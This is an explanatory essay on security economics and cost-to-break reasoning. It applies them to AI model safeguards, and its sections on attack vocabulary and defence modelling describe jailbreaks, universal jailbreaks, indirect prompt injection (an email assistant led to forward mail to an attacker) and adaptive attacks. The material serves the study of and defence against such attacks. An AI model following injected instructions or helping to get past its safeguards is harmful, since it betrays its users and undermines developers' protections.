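# Security as a matter of degree: what defenders pay, what attackers spend, and what follows for AI systems

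## What it means to say that security is a matter of degree

Most specialists in computer security hold that no useful system is safe from every attacker. On this view, an owner chooses how much protection to have, and more protection takes more money and effort and is less convenient, but makes breaking in harder or more expensive. Houses and payment cards are the usual examples. A burglar can get into almost any house, yet people in many places leave the door unlocked, while people in Manhattan may fit two or three locks. Forging a credit card takes little technology, and card companies tolerate some forgery because eliminating it would cost them more than the forgeries do. The same reasoning now appears in the debate about AI models, whose developers try to stop users from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks and have not fully succeeded.

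### Lampson, Saltzer and Schroeder, and the price of a break-in

The examples of the house and the card come from Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft. In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), he asked why almost every system in use was still extremely vulnerable after thirty years of research. He answered that security is expensive to set up and a nuisance to run, so people buy as little of it as they have learned they can get away with.

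Lampson wrote that security outside computing rests on value, locks and punishment. A thief weighs what he stands to gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Locks keep out casual intruders, and the police and courts provide most of the remaining protection. The owner compares the cost of protection with the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by its probability. Much better protection is available, such as the safe-deposit box, which banks have had a century to perfect with steel, concrete, time locks and multiple keys. But because it is expensive and inconvenient to reach, people use it only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace.

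Lampson's rule for when to stop paying for protection contains a slip. He advised accepting a risk that is smaller than the cost of recovery, but he had defined the risk as that cost times a probability, so it can never be larger. He evidently meant to compare the risk with the cost of protection, a comparison he had just set up.

Software seemed to avoid this trade-off because it is cheap to copy, never wears out, and cannot be drilled open. Early research focused mainly on national security, and the field developed alongside cryptography, which can come close to perfection. Lampson replied that secure systems are complicated and therefore contain mistakes, and that security gets in the way of other things people want. He gave more weight to the second problem, and reported that one large company had left the administrator password blank on more than half of its database servers. His main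 evidence is that customers complain about poor security but give up little money or convenience to improve it, from which he inferred that poor security does not cost them much. That inference is open to doubt because, as Lampson conceded, no accurate data exist on the cost of security failures, and because a person whose infected machine spreads a virus to strangers does not pay for the strangers' losses.

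In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975) borrowed the term "work factor" from analysts of physical security, who compare the work needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 such passwords, and an attacker will on average have to try about half of them. Someone typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need about thirteen days without a break. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered a large computer that tries a million passwords a second, which would need about a quarter of a second.

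How secure a password of a given length is depends on the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what they can spend. The attacker might be a bored student at a terminal or an industrial spy with a mainframe. The cost to break is the money, time or computing an attacker must spend on average before an attack succeeds, and it is undefined until someone has written down the threat model. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, therefore advises developers in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* to name the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they make.

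When Saltzer and Schroeder introduced the work factor, they listed it among principles that apply "only imperfectly" to computers, because defeating many protection mechanisms by systematic trial may be logically impossible. Attackers instead wait for a hardware fault or search for a programming mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take. Saltzer and Schroeder had no doubt that such mistakes exist. Testers had tried to penetrate a large number of general-purpose systems and had got into all of them. They linked this result to the goal of preventing all unauthorised use, which requires a designer to show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

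Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied both lines of thought to machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Papernot, then at Google, started from Lampson's houses and cards and asked whether learning systems might avoid the need to keep weighing protection against recovery. Several of the defences he discussed only make attacks harder. If a model withholds predictions it is unsure of, for example, an attacker can still look for inputs that produce confident errors, but this takes more work. The work factor can also rule a defence out. Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs, and Papernot saw little sense in designing one that no machine can solve when human workers will solve them in bulk for very little money. He added that attacks are much easier when the defender has to commit first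 and the attacker can study the result. Developers commit first in this way when they release a model.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that security is a matter of degree may be asserting any of the following:

- No useful system is perfectly secure.
- Cost to break measures how secure a system is.
- Defenders should stop spending at the point where a further dollar saves less than a dollar of expected loss.

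The evidence that no system is perfectly secure is a long record of broken systems, and AI models have so far added to it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the models' defences are improving but that vulnerabilities remain. A record of failures cannot show that perfect security is impossible, because that would take a mathematical proof.

When an attack consists of repeated tries, the cost to break a system is easy to measure. It is the cost of one try divided by its chance of success. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a policy note from an American advocacy group, gives the example of five defences in a row, each of which stops 90 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 100,000 gets past all five. An attacker would then need 100,000 tries on average, which would cost $1,000 at one cent a try. ARI states the assumption of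 independence, but the $1,000 figure depends heavily on it, because an attacker who learns from each failure, or who finds one kind of input that all five defences miss, pays far less.

Under the stopping rule, a defender uses such measurements to buy a defence only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a shop would lose $10,000 in a burglary and the chance of one is 5 percent a year, an expected annual loss of $500. A lock that costs $100 a year would cut the chance to 2 percent and save $300 a year. Adding an alarm for another $200 a year would cut it to 1 percent and save $100 more. An owner who follows the rule buys the lock but not the alarm, and accepts the remaining expected loss of $200 a year, which is called the residual risk. Lampson's slides summarise the rule as "buy only what you need", and economists have since formalised it.

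A person can accept that every system has flaws and still reject the stopping rule. The rule depends on two assumptions, that money can make good the loss and that whoever sets the budget also bears the damage. Both hold for the shopkeeper, but neither holds for a company whose AI model helps somebody start an epidemic. Lampson treated national security as a different case, with higher stakes and no courts to punish the attacker, where "it's more important not to make mistakes". A person can also accept that security can be measured and deny that every system has flaws. A cryptographer can count the possible keys to a cipher, much as Saltzer and Schroeder counted passwords, and choose a key so long that no attacker could afford the search.

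*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's in-house team of attackers, defines the goal of practical security as raising the cost of an attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. This resembles Lampson's stopping rule, but it weighs the attacker's costs and gains rather than the owner's. A thief who can sell a stolen $300 car radio for $30 will give up once the theft is more than $30 worth of trouble, while an owner deciding whether to buy an alarm has to consider the $300 and the broken window. Microsoft's team judged in January 2025 that most AI models were cheap to attack, and thought this explained why real attackers seldom use expensive methods.

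### The vocabulary of attacks on AI models

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help, such as a filter that blocks answers about growing a dangerous pathogen. Other safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it and banning accounts. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests too, which is called a false refusal, as when a pharmacist asks what dose of a drug is fatal and the filter blocks the answer.

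A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write working malware, then provide the code when the user rephrases the request. Testers measure how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it gets the model to answer. A jailbreak that succeeds on 16 of 20 requests has a rate of 80 percent.

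A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area, such as a single wording that gets answers to nearly every question about explosives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the testing organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75 percent in at least one field. The finder pays for such a jailbreak once and can then reuse it or pass it on, so testers estimate the price of universal jailbreaks in particular. Timm and colleagues found that this price varies more than a hundredfold between leading models. They found no universal jailbreak for two of the four main models they compared. One of the two was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from that model. An unsuccessful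 search gives a minimum price only for attackers who search in the same way, and others may know a cheaper method.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system will read and the system follows them. The American standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example, in its classification of attacks on machine learning, of an email assistant that forwards its user's messages to an attacker's inbox. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because it also uses "prompt injection" for instructions that users type in themselves.

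An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. For example, an attacker who knows the confidence level below which Papernot's cautious model gives no answer will look for inputs that land just above it. NIST observes that new defences often appear very powerful and then fail quickly against attacks their designers had not foreseen, so a good result against earlier attacks is weak evidence of a defence's cost to break.

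Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's team, for example, has hidden instructions in documents to see whether AI products would leak private data. People disagree about how much red-teaming can establish. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found that the term had no settled meaning in AI. They thought the practice valuable, but close to "security theater" when companies or regulators offer it as the answer to every risk. NIST warns that such evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could find.

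### Why a general-purpose model is harder to protect

Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse everything by default and then list what each user may do. That advice works for an airline booking program, where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight, and the program refuses everything else. A conversational AI model accepts any text, so nobody can write such a list. Papernot pointed out that developers often choose machine learning because they cannot define the valid inputs in advance, and that a model will answer even where no answer makes sense. He described an insurer's model that sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk, and has to pick one of the three even when given the records of someone who is only short-sighted.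 Accepting any text also gives attackers a huge number of inputs to try. Timm and colleagues could assemble more than 100 million candidate jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources.

Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document reaches the model in the same form as a sentence from its user. NIST traces many of the models' weaknesses to this.

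Unlike a booking program, a general-purpose model may be able to explain how to grow a bacterium, because it learns wanted and unwanted abilities together from a wide range of text. Later training curbs the unwanted abilities without necessarily removing them, so an attacker may be able to recover them. Deleting the knowledge would hurt honest users, because much of what a vaccine researcher needs to know about a virus would also help someone who wanted to spread it. ARI reports that current methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous material leave some of it behind and make the models worse at other things.

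Safeguards therefore have to distinguish between people who may be asking the same question, and they get in the way of other things more than a door lock does. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, concludes that modern models already have a strong baseline of safety, and that further defences may add only a little protection while increasing false refusals and computing costs and making the model less useful. How much protection they add depends on the model and the attack. Unlike a locksmith, a company that runs its model on its own servers can watch attempts to get past its safeguards, ban the people who make them and update the safeguards for every customer at once.

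### Objections

Some researchers want guarantees of security rather than the cost estimates this view offers. Papernot drew on Lampson, but ended by urging machine learning researchers to work towards the kind of formal definitions and proofs that had strengthened cryptographic protocols. Others doubt that anyone can measure the cost to break a system because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, no one can predict how long it will take to find an unknown mistake. Still others hold that some losses, such as the mass harm that ARI fears from a single successful attack, should not be traded for any amount of money.

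## Economic models of how much to defend and when an attack pays

The shopkeeper who bought a lock and declined an alarm knew what each product would do. Companies usually have a harder choice, because they can spend almost any sum on security and each extra dollar tends to buy less protection than the one before. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much such a company should spend. Economists still treat this model as the standard starting point.

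### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model describes a firm with some information to protect, such as a list of customers. It uses three quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
- L, the potential loss, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one.
- z is the amount the firm spends on extra security.

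A breach function, S(z, v), gives the chance that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z on security. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the chance is v if the firm spends nothing, that each further dollar lowers it by less than the last, and that enough spending can bring it as close to zero as the firm likes but never to zero. The model therefore assumes that no vulnerable system becomes perfectly secure, so it cannot count as evidence for that claim.

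A firm that spends nothing expects to lose vL, and a firm that spends z expects to lose S(z, v)L. The net benefit of spending z is therefore

[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The net benefit of security spending is largest where the next dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which is Lampson's stopping rule written as an equation.

Suppose an attack is certain and the chance that it succeeds is S = v/(αz + 1), where v is the chance with no security spending, z is the amount spent, and α measures how much security a dollar buys. If v = 0.5, α = 0.00001 and a breach would lose L = $1,000,000, the next dollar spent reduces the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)² dollars. Spending is worthwhile until this saving falls to one dollar. Since αvL = 5, that happens when αz + 1 = √5, which gives z = (√5 − 1)/0.00001, or about $123,600. The chance of a breach is then 0.5/√5, or about 22 percent.

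| Spending on security | Chance of breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $333,300 | $383,300 |
| $123,600 | 22% | $223,600 | $347,200 |
| $200,000 | 17% | $166,700 | $366,700 |
| $400,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |

A firm that spends $400,000 on security is much safer than one that spends nothing, but on average it ends up with no more money. At the best level of spending, the firm accepts an expected loss of $223,600, because another $100,000 of security would reduce that loss by only about $69,000.

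The most exposed information may not deserve the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, shows why with an imaginary maker of household appliances that adds security $1 million at a time. The firm spends $4 million on data worth $100 million with a 20 percent chance of a breach, but $3 million on data of the same value with an 80 percent chance. The guide assumes that spending lowers the chance of a breach faster for the more exposed data. The first $3 million spent on that data cuts the expected loss from $80 million to $1.25 million, so a fourth million could prevent little further loss.

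Security spending can also reduce the risk of a breach by too little to be worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb gave a second breach function, v^(αz+1), under which highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. Their example of highly vulnerable information is the news that a company wants to sell one of its businesses. So many people know about the sale that no affordable monitoring would keep it secret.

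### The 1/e ceiling and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their families of breach functions, the best amount to spend on security is always less than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss without extra security. In the worked example, that expected loss is $500,000, so the ceiling is about $183,900, well above the best spending of $123,600.

The ceiling comes from the shape of the curves. The worked example belongs to the family v/(αz + 1)^β, with β = 1. For any curve in this family, a firm should spend at most (β/(β + 1))^(β+1) of its expected loss. That share is 25 percent when β = 1 and 30 percent when β = 2, and it approaches 37 percent as β grows. Early spending produces most of the reduction in risk on all these curves, so the firm can stop early.

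Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every curve that meets their assumptions. Willemson's 2006 paper, *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He started with curves on which a large enough budget eliminates the vulnerability, adjusted them to fit the original assumptions, and found cases where the best spending comes close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the share came close to 100 percent.

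For example, suppose a firm expects to lose $500,000 and could remove the risk completely by spending $450,000 on security, with every dollar working as well as the last. Each dollar then reduces the expected loss by $1.11, so the firm should spend the full $450,000. According to Willemson, Hausken had already shown that the best level of spending could exceed the ceiling by changing the assumptions more drastically, for instance by using a logistic curve, on which the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more.

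*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians have since extended the ceiling to many other curves, so it does not depend on just two formulas. The ceiling also requires that a firm can buy security in small amounts without a large initial fixed cost. Willemson's more basic objection was that nobody had given a reason to think any of these curves describes a real system. Until someone measures how breaches fall as spending rises, a manager who cites the 37 percent figure is relying on an assumption about the curve.

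The ceiling also depends on whose losses L includes. Gordon and Loeb originally counted only the firm's own, and a later extension added the losses of outsiders. If a breach in the worked example also cost other people $9 million, the best spending for everyone together would rise to about $607,000. That is more than the $500,000 the firm expects to lose, so a firm that counts only its own losses would never choose to spend that much.

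### When an attack pays

Gordon and Loeb held the number of attacks fixed, whatever the firm did. An attacker who wants money has a calculation of their own, and an attack pays when

p × G > C + K,

where p is the chance of success, G the gain, C the cost of the attempt and K the expected penalty, meaning the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of yielding $50,000, costs $6,000 and carries an expected penalty of $3,000. The attacker expects to gain $10,000 for $9,000, so the attack pays. It would stop paying if the defender raised its cost by more than $1,000 or pushed the chance of success below 18 percent. Better policing would have the same effect if it raised the expected penalty above $4,000.

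*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a simpler version in which the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses. It argues that AI will increase attacks by raising the chance of success per dollar spent. This argument holds even when the gain and the loss differ, as they usually do. The thief with the car radio gained a tenth of what the owner lost, and someone who releases a pathogen may gain nothing they could sell.

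What each attacker pays also depends on how many people share the cost of finding the method. Suppose that a method costs $10,000 to find and $1 to use, always works, and carries no risk of punishment. A single user needs to gain more than $10,001 to profit. If 1,000 users split the cost of finding it, each pays $10 plus the $1 and needs to gain more than $11. If the finder publishes the method to build a reputation, everyone else pays only the $1.

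A universal jailbreak is a method of this kind, and blocking it quickly raises the cost per user. If the model's developer blocks it after ten uses, each of the ten users needs to gain more than $1,001 for the attack to pay. This makes the attack about ninety times as expensive per user, although the method is no harder to find.

### One flaw against all of them

Finding the method may take much less work than preventing anyone from finding it. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates this with a program that has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, a large staff and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

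With a million bugs to find, an hour of testing finds one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 on average, so Paddy finds one a year. Brian finds about 10,000 a year, which is 1 percent of the total, so the chance that he misses Paddy's bug is 99 percent. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but Brian would need 100 million hours of testing to reach those figures.) Brian would have to test for about 230 years to have a 90 percent chance of finding Paddy's bug.

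Brian's work barely changes the time needed to break the system either. After a year of repairs, which took Brian 10 million hours, 990,000 bugs remain, and Paddy needs 1,010 hours to find one instead of 1,000.

Anderson considered several things that might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only 1 percent of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100,000 hours, which is still far less than Brian spends, and has to recruit a hundred volunteers or trade discoveries with other groups. Brian does better if one repair removes a whole class of bugs. If half the dangerous bugs involve the same mistake in handling memory, for instance, a new compiler might remove them all and double the time Paddy needs to find one. Designers can also make the part of the system that enforces security small enough for testers to find all its bugs, although Anderson thought this unlikely in commercial software because it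 would make life harder for the programmers whom platform companies want to attract.

The argument depends on there being many bugs and on testers finding different ones. If Brian and Paddy used the same tool, which found the same bugs in the same order, Brian would find them first. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites work by Brady and colleagues which found that testing ordinary software has diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone. Defenders have less reason to hope that they can remove whole classes of attack at once from AI models, because a fix that blocks one malicious prompt may not block paraphrases of it.

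### Shared defences and free riding

Anderson's main argument was about incentives. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud. Anderson thought this was because American banks had a reason to spend the money well.

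Matters get more complicated when several people protect the same system. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, showed that the result depends on how their efforts combine, and used the walls of a city to distinguish three cases:

- Total effort: everyone works on one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work.
- Weakest link: the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as its lowest point.
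- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

When security depends on total effort or on the best single effort, the person with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work and the others free ride. Security ends up too low because that person ignores the benefit to the others. In the weakest-link case, the person with the least to gain per dollar sets the level for everybody, since no one benefits from exceeding the lowest effort. If people differ in what effort costs them, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

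Safeguards on AI models resemble the weakest-link case when an attacker can choose between models. Someone who wants help with malware will go to whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak. Further spending by the most careful developer does little to protect the public unless its model can do something dangerous that the others cannot, which is more likely for the most capable models.

Varian's remedies also differ between the cases. When security depends on total effort, a court or regulator can make whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. This does not always work when security depends on the weakest link, because people who expect compensation have less reason to protect their own part of the system. Varian showed that a standard of care can solve this problem, because people owe damages only if they fall below the standard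 and so have a reason to meet it.

### When attackers respond to the defence

Varian also added an attacker whose efforts cancel out the defender's. Each side divides the cost of a unit of effort by what it stands to gain or lose, and if the defender's ratio is smaller, the attacker gives up. Suppose a unit of effort costs each side $1, the defender would lose $1,000 and the attacker would gain $100. The defender's ratio is 0.001 and the attacker's is 0.01, so the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. If automation cuts the attacker's cost to 5 cents, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.0005. The defender has to make the greatest effort possible, but the attacks continue.

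The Gordon–Loeb calculation also changes if the attacker can give up. Suppose the firm in the worked example faces an attacker who would gain $100,000 from a breach and must spend $15,000 on each attempt. The attack stops paying once its chance of success falls to 15 percent, which the firm can achieve by spending $233,300. That is the firm's total cost, because no attack follows. If it instead used the original formula and accepted attacks, its cost would be $347,200. The firm should therefore spend nearly twice what Gordon and Loeb would advise, or about 47 percent of the original expected loss, well over their ceiling.

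If an attempt costs the attacker only $10,000, the firm must cut the chance of success to 10 percent to deter it. That would cost $400,000, so the firm does better to spend $123,600 and accept the attacks. A small change in the attacker's cost can therefore change the firm's best policy from deterring attacks to tolerating them.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems. Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The defender moves first, dividing money between finding weaknesses before attackers do and repairing damage quickly after an attack. The attacker sees the result and decides how hard to search for weaknesses. Depending on the costs, the defender should pay for both, only one or neither. Quick repair can be worth buying even if it doesn't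 prevent break-ins, because it shortens the time in which an attacker can profit from one.

The same paper gives a formula for how many rounds of testing it takes to find and repair every weakness in a fixed list. If there are N possible attacks, and each round has a chance of at least ε of finding any given one that still works, then ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to find and repair them all with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 attacks, a 1 percent chance per round and 95 percent confidence, that is about 1,220 rounds. Making the list a hundred times longer raises the number only to about 1,680, while cutting the chance of discovery to a tenth raises it to about 12,200. Improving the chance of finding each attack therefore reduces testing far more than shortening the list does.

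With Anderson's figures of a million bugs and a 1 percent chance of finding each one in a year, the formula puts Brian's time at almost 1,700 years. The formula also assumes that every repair works and that no later update undoes it. Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can weaken a model's earlier safeguards, and that using more varied test prompts does not prove that testing will eventually find every weakness.

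*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker who uses AI both to strengthen the attack and to weaken the defence. Suppose that attacks on an undefended system succeed half the time and that the defence cuts this to 20 percent. In Bono's formula, an attacker whose AI doubles the strength of the attack succeeds 33 percent of the time. If the AI also makes the defence half as effective, for example by finding ways to evade its detectors, the success rate rises to 44 percent. The attacker has more defence to weaken when the defender has invested more. Bono finds that the best level of defence spending against such an attacker is higher than Gordon and Loeb's.

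Bono argues that running AI attacks against one's own system helps but does not remove the problem, because defenders still have to turn each discovery into a change that is safe to install. He puts more weight on whether defenders can use what they learn from an attack on one system to detect attacks on others. If they can do so fully, an attacker gains nothing from having many systems to choose from. Companies have too little reason to share such information, since their competitors get most of the benefit, and they are overly inclined to buy private protection that only diverts attackers to other companies. Bono has not proved this last argument about many defenders, though it follows from ordinary reasoning about public goods.

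*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a narrower problem, which is how much a firm should spend on defence for each unit of AI it deploys. The firm should spend √(λθ) − 1 per unit, where θ is the capability of the AI and λ is the size of the losses from a breach, and nothing if λθ is 1 or less. If λθ rises from 4 to 9, spending per unit doubles from 1 to 2.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats each exchange with a chatbot as a move in a game between an attacker and a defender. The defending program tries to predict jailbreaks and block them in advance. In the experiments, it reduced dense clusters of working jailbreaks to isolated ones. Isolated jailbreaks are presumably harder to find, but the game does not include prices, so the result does not show how much it would cost to break the system.

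Nobody can yet use these models to set a budget. Bono measures both sides' investment in abstract units and leaves out the conversion from dollars, while Majumdar and Chavan use numerical examples to illustrate their results. The models are more useful for showing which quantities matter, and a developer could measure several of those, such as the speed of repair and the attacker's cost of searching.

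### Losses that nobody can estimate

All these calculations need the probability of a loss and its size. A company can estimate both for stolen payment cards because it has seen thousands of thefts, but it has no such record for an AI model that helps somebody start an epidemic. Gordon and Loeb wrote that they did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets, and that there was no simple way to work out the probabilities even in ordinary cases.

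Another reason for the exclusion was that their model assumes a risk-neutral firm, which treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million exactly like a certain loss of $10,000. People who face ruin would pay more than the expected loss to remove the danger, so their best level of spending is higher than the formula gives. How much higher depends on how much they fear the outcome.

A rough estimate of the potential loss may be good enough, because the resulting error in the budget can be proportionally smaller. With the breach function from the worked example, raising the potential loss from $100 million to $10 billion raises the best level of spending from about $2.1 million to about $22 million, so a hundredfold error in the loss leads to about a tenfold error in the budget. A tenfold error is still large, though, and a different breach function would give a different result.

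A better reply is to ask how effective a safeguard would have to be to justify its price. A safeguard that costs $10 million and guards against a $10 billion disaster pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Experts may be able to judge whether it does so even when they disagree about how likely the disaster is. The method still requires putting a price on the disaster, so people who refuse to put a price on mass death will not accept it.

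Even a perfect estimate would not give the developer the right incentive. A company worth $5 billion cannot lose more than $5 billion, even if the harm to others comes to $100 billion, so it would leave most of the damage out of its calculation. Varian's fine would not correct this, because the company could not pay it. A standard of care that applies before any harm occurs avoids this problem.

Given this objection, a developer cannot use the formula to set a budget against catastrophe but can still compare two safeguards by how much each dollar spent on them adds to an attacker's costs. That comparison does not require an estimate of the loss.

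### Attackers who do not care about the price

The high cost of an attack may deter criminals who want money, but a terrorist may value the attack above any sum and expect to die in it. G is then enormous and K is close to zero in the attacker's inequality, so the attack appears to pay at almost any cost.

Such an attacker can still run out of money. A group with $50,000 cannot carry out an attack that costs $200,000, however much it wants to. The cost to break is then a barrier rather than a deterrent, so the defender needs to know what the group can spend, not what it hopes to gain. Reuse weakens the barrier, because a group that cannot afford to find a jailbreak can copy a published one. Strengthening an AI model's safeguards also stops helping once breaking them costs the group more than hiring a chemist, because it will hire the chemist instead.

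Most companies cannot come close to making an attack too expensive for a state. Anderson was finishing his paper when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place, and he added a postscript on how to defend against attackers who can strike anywhere. He thought that it would not be enough for each target to defend itself, and that deterrence and retribution might also be needed. His precedent was piracy, which several European governments had once used as a tool of policy. Suppressing it took treaties, naval campaigns and the overthrow of some governments over more than a century, and Anderson thought the cost of piracy to business was the deciding political factor.

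## Proofs about whether complete security is possible

Even a state that can outspend any company cannot read a message properly encrypted with a one-time pad. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and his proof is the best counterexample to the claim that nothing is secure.

### Ciphers that no budget can break

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message. The sender numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. For example, the key MNB turns YES into KRT. An eavesdropper who sees KRT can try all 17,576 three-letter keys, but the key XRV turns NAY into KRT, and every other three-letter text also has a key that produces KRT. All the keys are equally likely, so the search reveals nothing about the message, no matter how fast the computer is.

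Shannon also proved that a cipher needs a key at least as long as the message to have perfect secrecy. The two sides must share the key secretly in advance and never use any part of it twice. Soviet suppliers duplicated some pages of their one-time pads in 1942, which let American codebreakers later read part of the traffic. A one-time pad also does not protect a message from being changed. Someone who already knows that the message is YES can alter the encrypted text so that it decrypts to NAY, without learning the key.

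Because pads are awkward, almost everyone uses a short key many times over. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American campaign group, showed that a 56-bit key was too short by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. A 128-bit key has almost 5 × 10²¹ times as many possible values as a 56-bit key.

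Key length is therefore also a matter of degree, but increasing it greatly favors the defender. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, whereas a firm in the Gordon–Loeb model gets less protection from each further dollar it spends.

The figure of 10¹³ years depends on the assumption that nobody knows a faster method than trying every key. Decades of failed attempts to find one support that assumption for the best ciphers, but no one has proved it. Security is less certain for public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secrets over the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that whether public-key encryption is fundamentally secure is still an open mathematical problem. A large quantum computer would break the older public-key methods, and Ornes (2023) warns in *Inside the quest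 for unbreakable encryption* that there may be no methods that a quantum computer can't break.

Attackers seldom need to settle these questions, because a cipher protects a message only between sender and recipient. They can steal the key, exploit a bug in the encryption program, or persuade the recipient to forward the message. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, revisits his 2010 warning that cryptography is "singularly ill-suited" to the main problems of network security, such as viruses, stolen card numbers and break-ins.

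### Software that comes with a proof

Mistakes in programs are the only item on that list that mathematics can also address. seL4 is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may access. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical specification requires. A computer checked every step. The proof went further than the thorough testing Anderson had in mind for small security programs, because it showed that no departures from the specification remained. It took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about two.

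The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written machine-level code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler, but the proof still assumes correct hardware, and in 2018 researchers showed that many common processors leak secrets through the timing of their operations. The proof also covers only the kernel. An email program running on seL4 can still send a password to a thief who asks for it, because the kernel's specification doesn't cover which emails a program should send.

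A similar proof for a chatbot would need a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, which nobody has.

### Margins in cryptography, ordinary systems and machine learning

Carlini's lecture *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, from his time at Google, compares the odds of a successful attack in three fields. He credits the comparison to David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia. The table adds what an attacker would pay on average if each attempt cost one cent and the attempts were independent.

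| Field | Chance that an attack succeeds | Average cost to break | Chance at which specialists call it broken | Average cost to break then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | $3.4 × 10³⁶ | 2⁻¹²⁷ | $1.7 × 10³⁶ |
| Ordinary computer systems | 2⁻³² | $43 million | 2⁻²⁰ | $10,500 |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ | 2 cents | 2⁰ | 1 cent |

Cryptographers hold security to a stricter standard than machine learning researchers, who count a defence as intact if it stops half the attacks. Cryptographers call a cipher broken when the attacker's chance of success merely doubles, even if the attack would still cost more than all the money in the world.

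These are round numbers for a slide, and they depend on what the attacker does. *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, 2017) gives machine learning odds of 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁶ for an attacker who guesses at random, but attackers usually do better than that. Carlini and his colleagues tested 13 defences that had appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them, reducing the defended systems' accuracy under attack to about zero.

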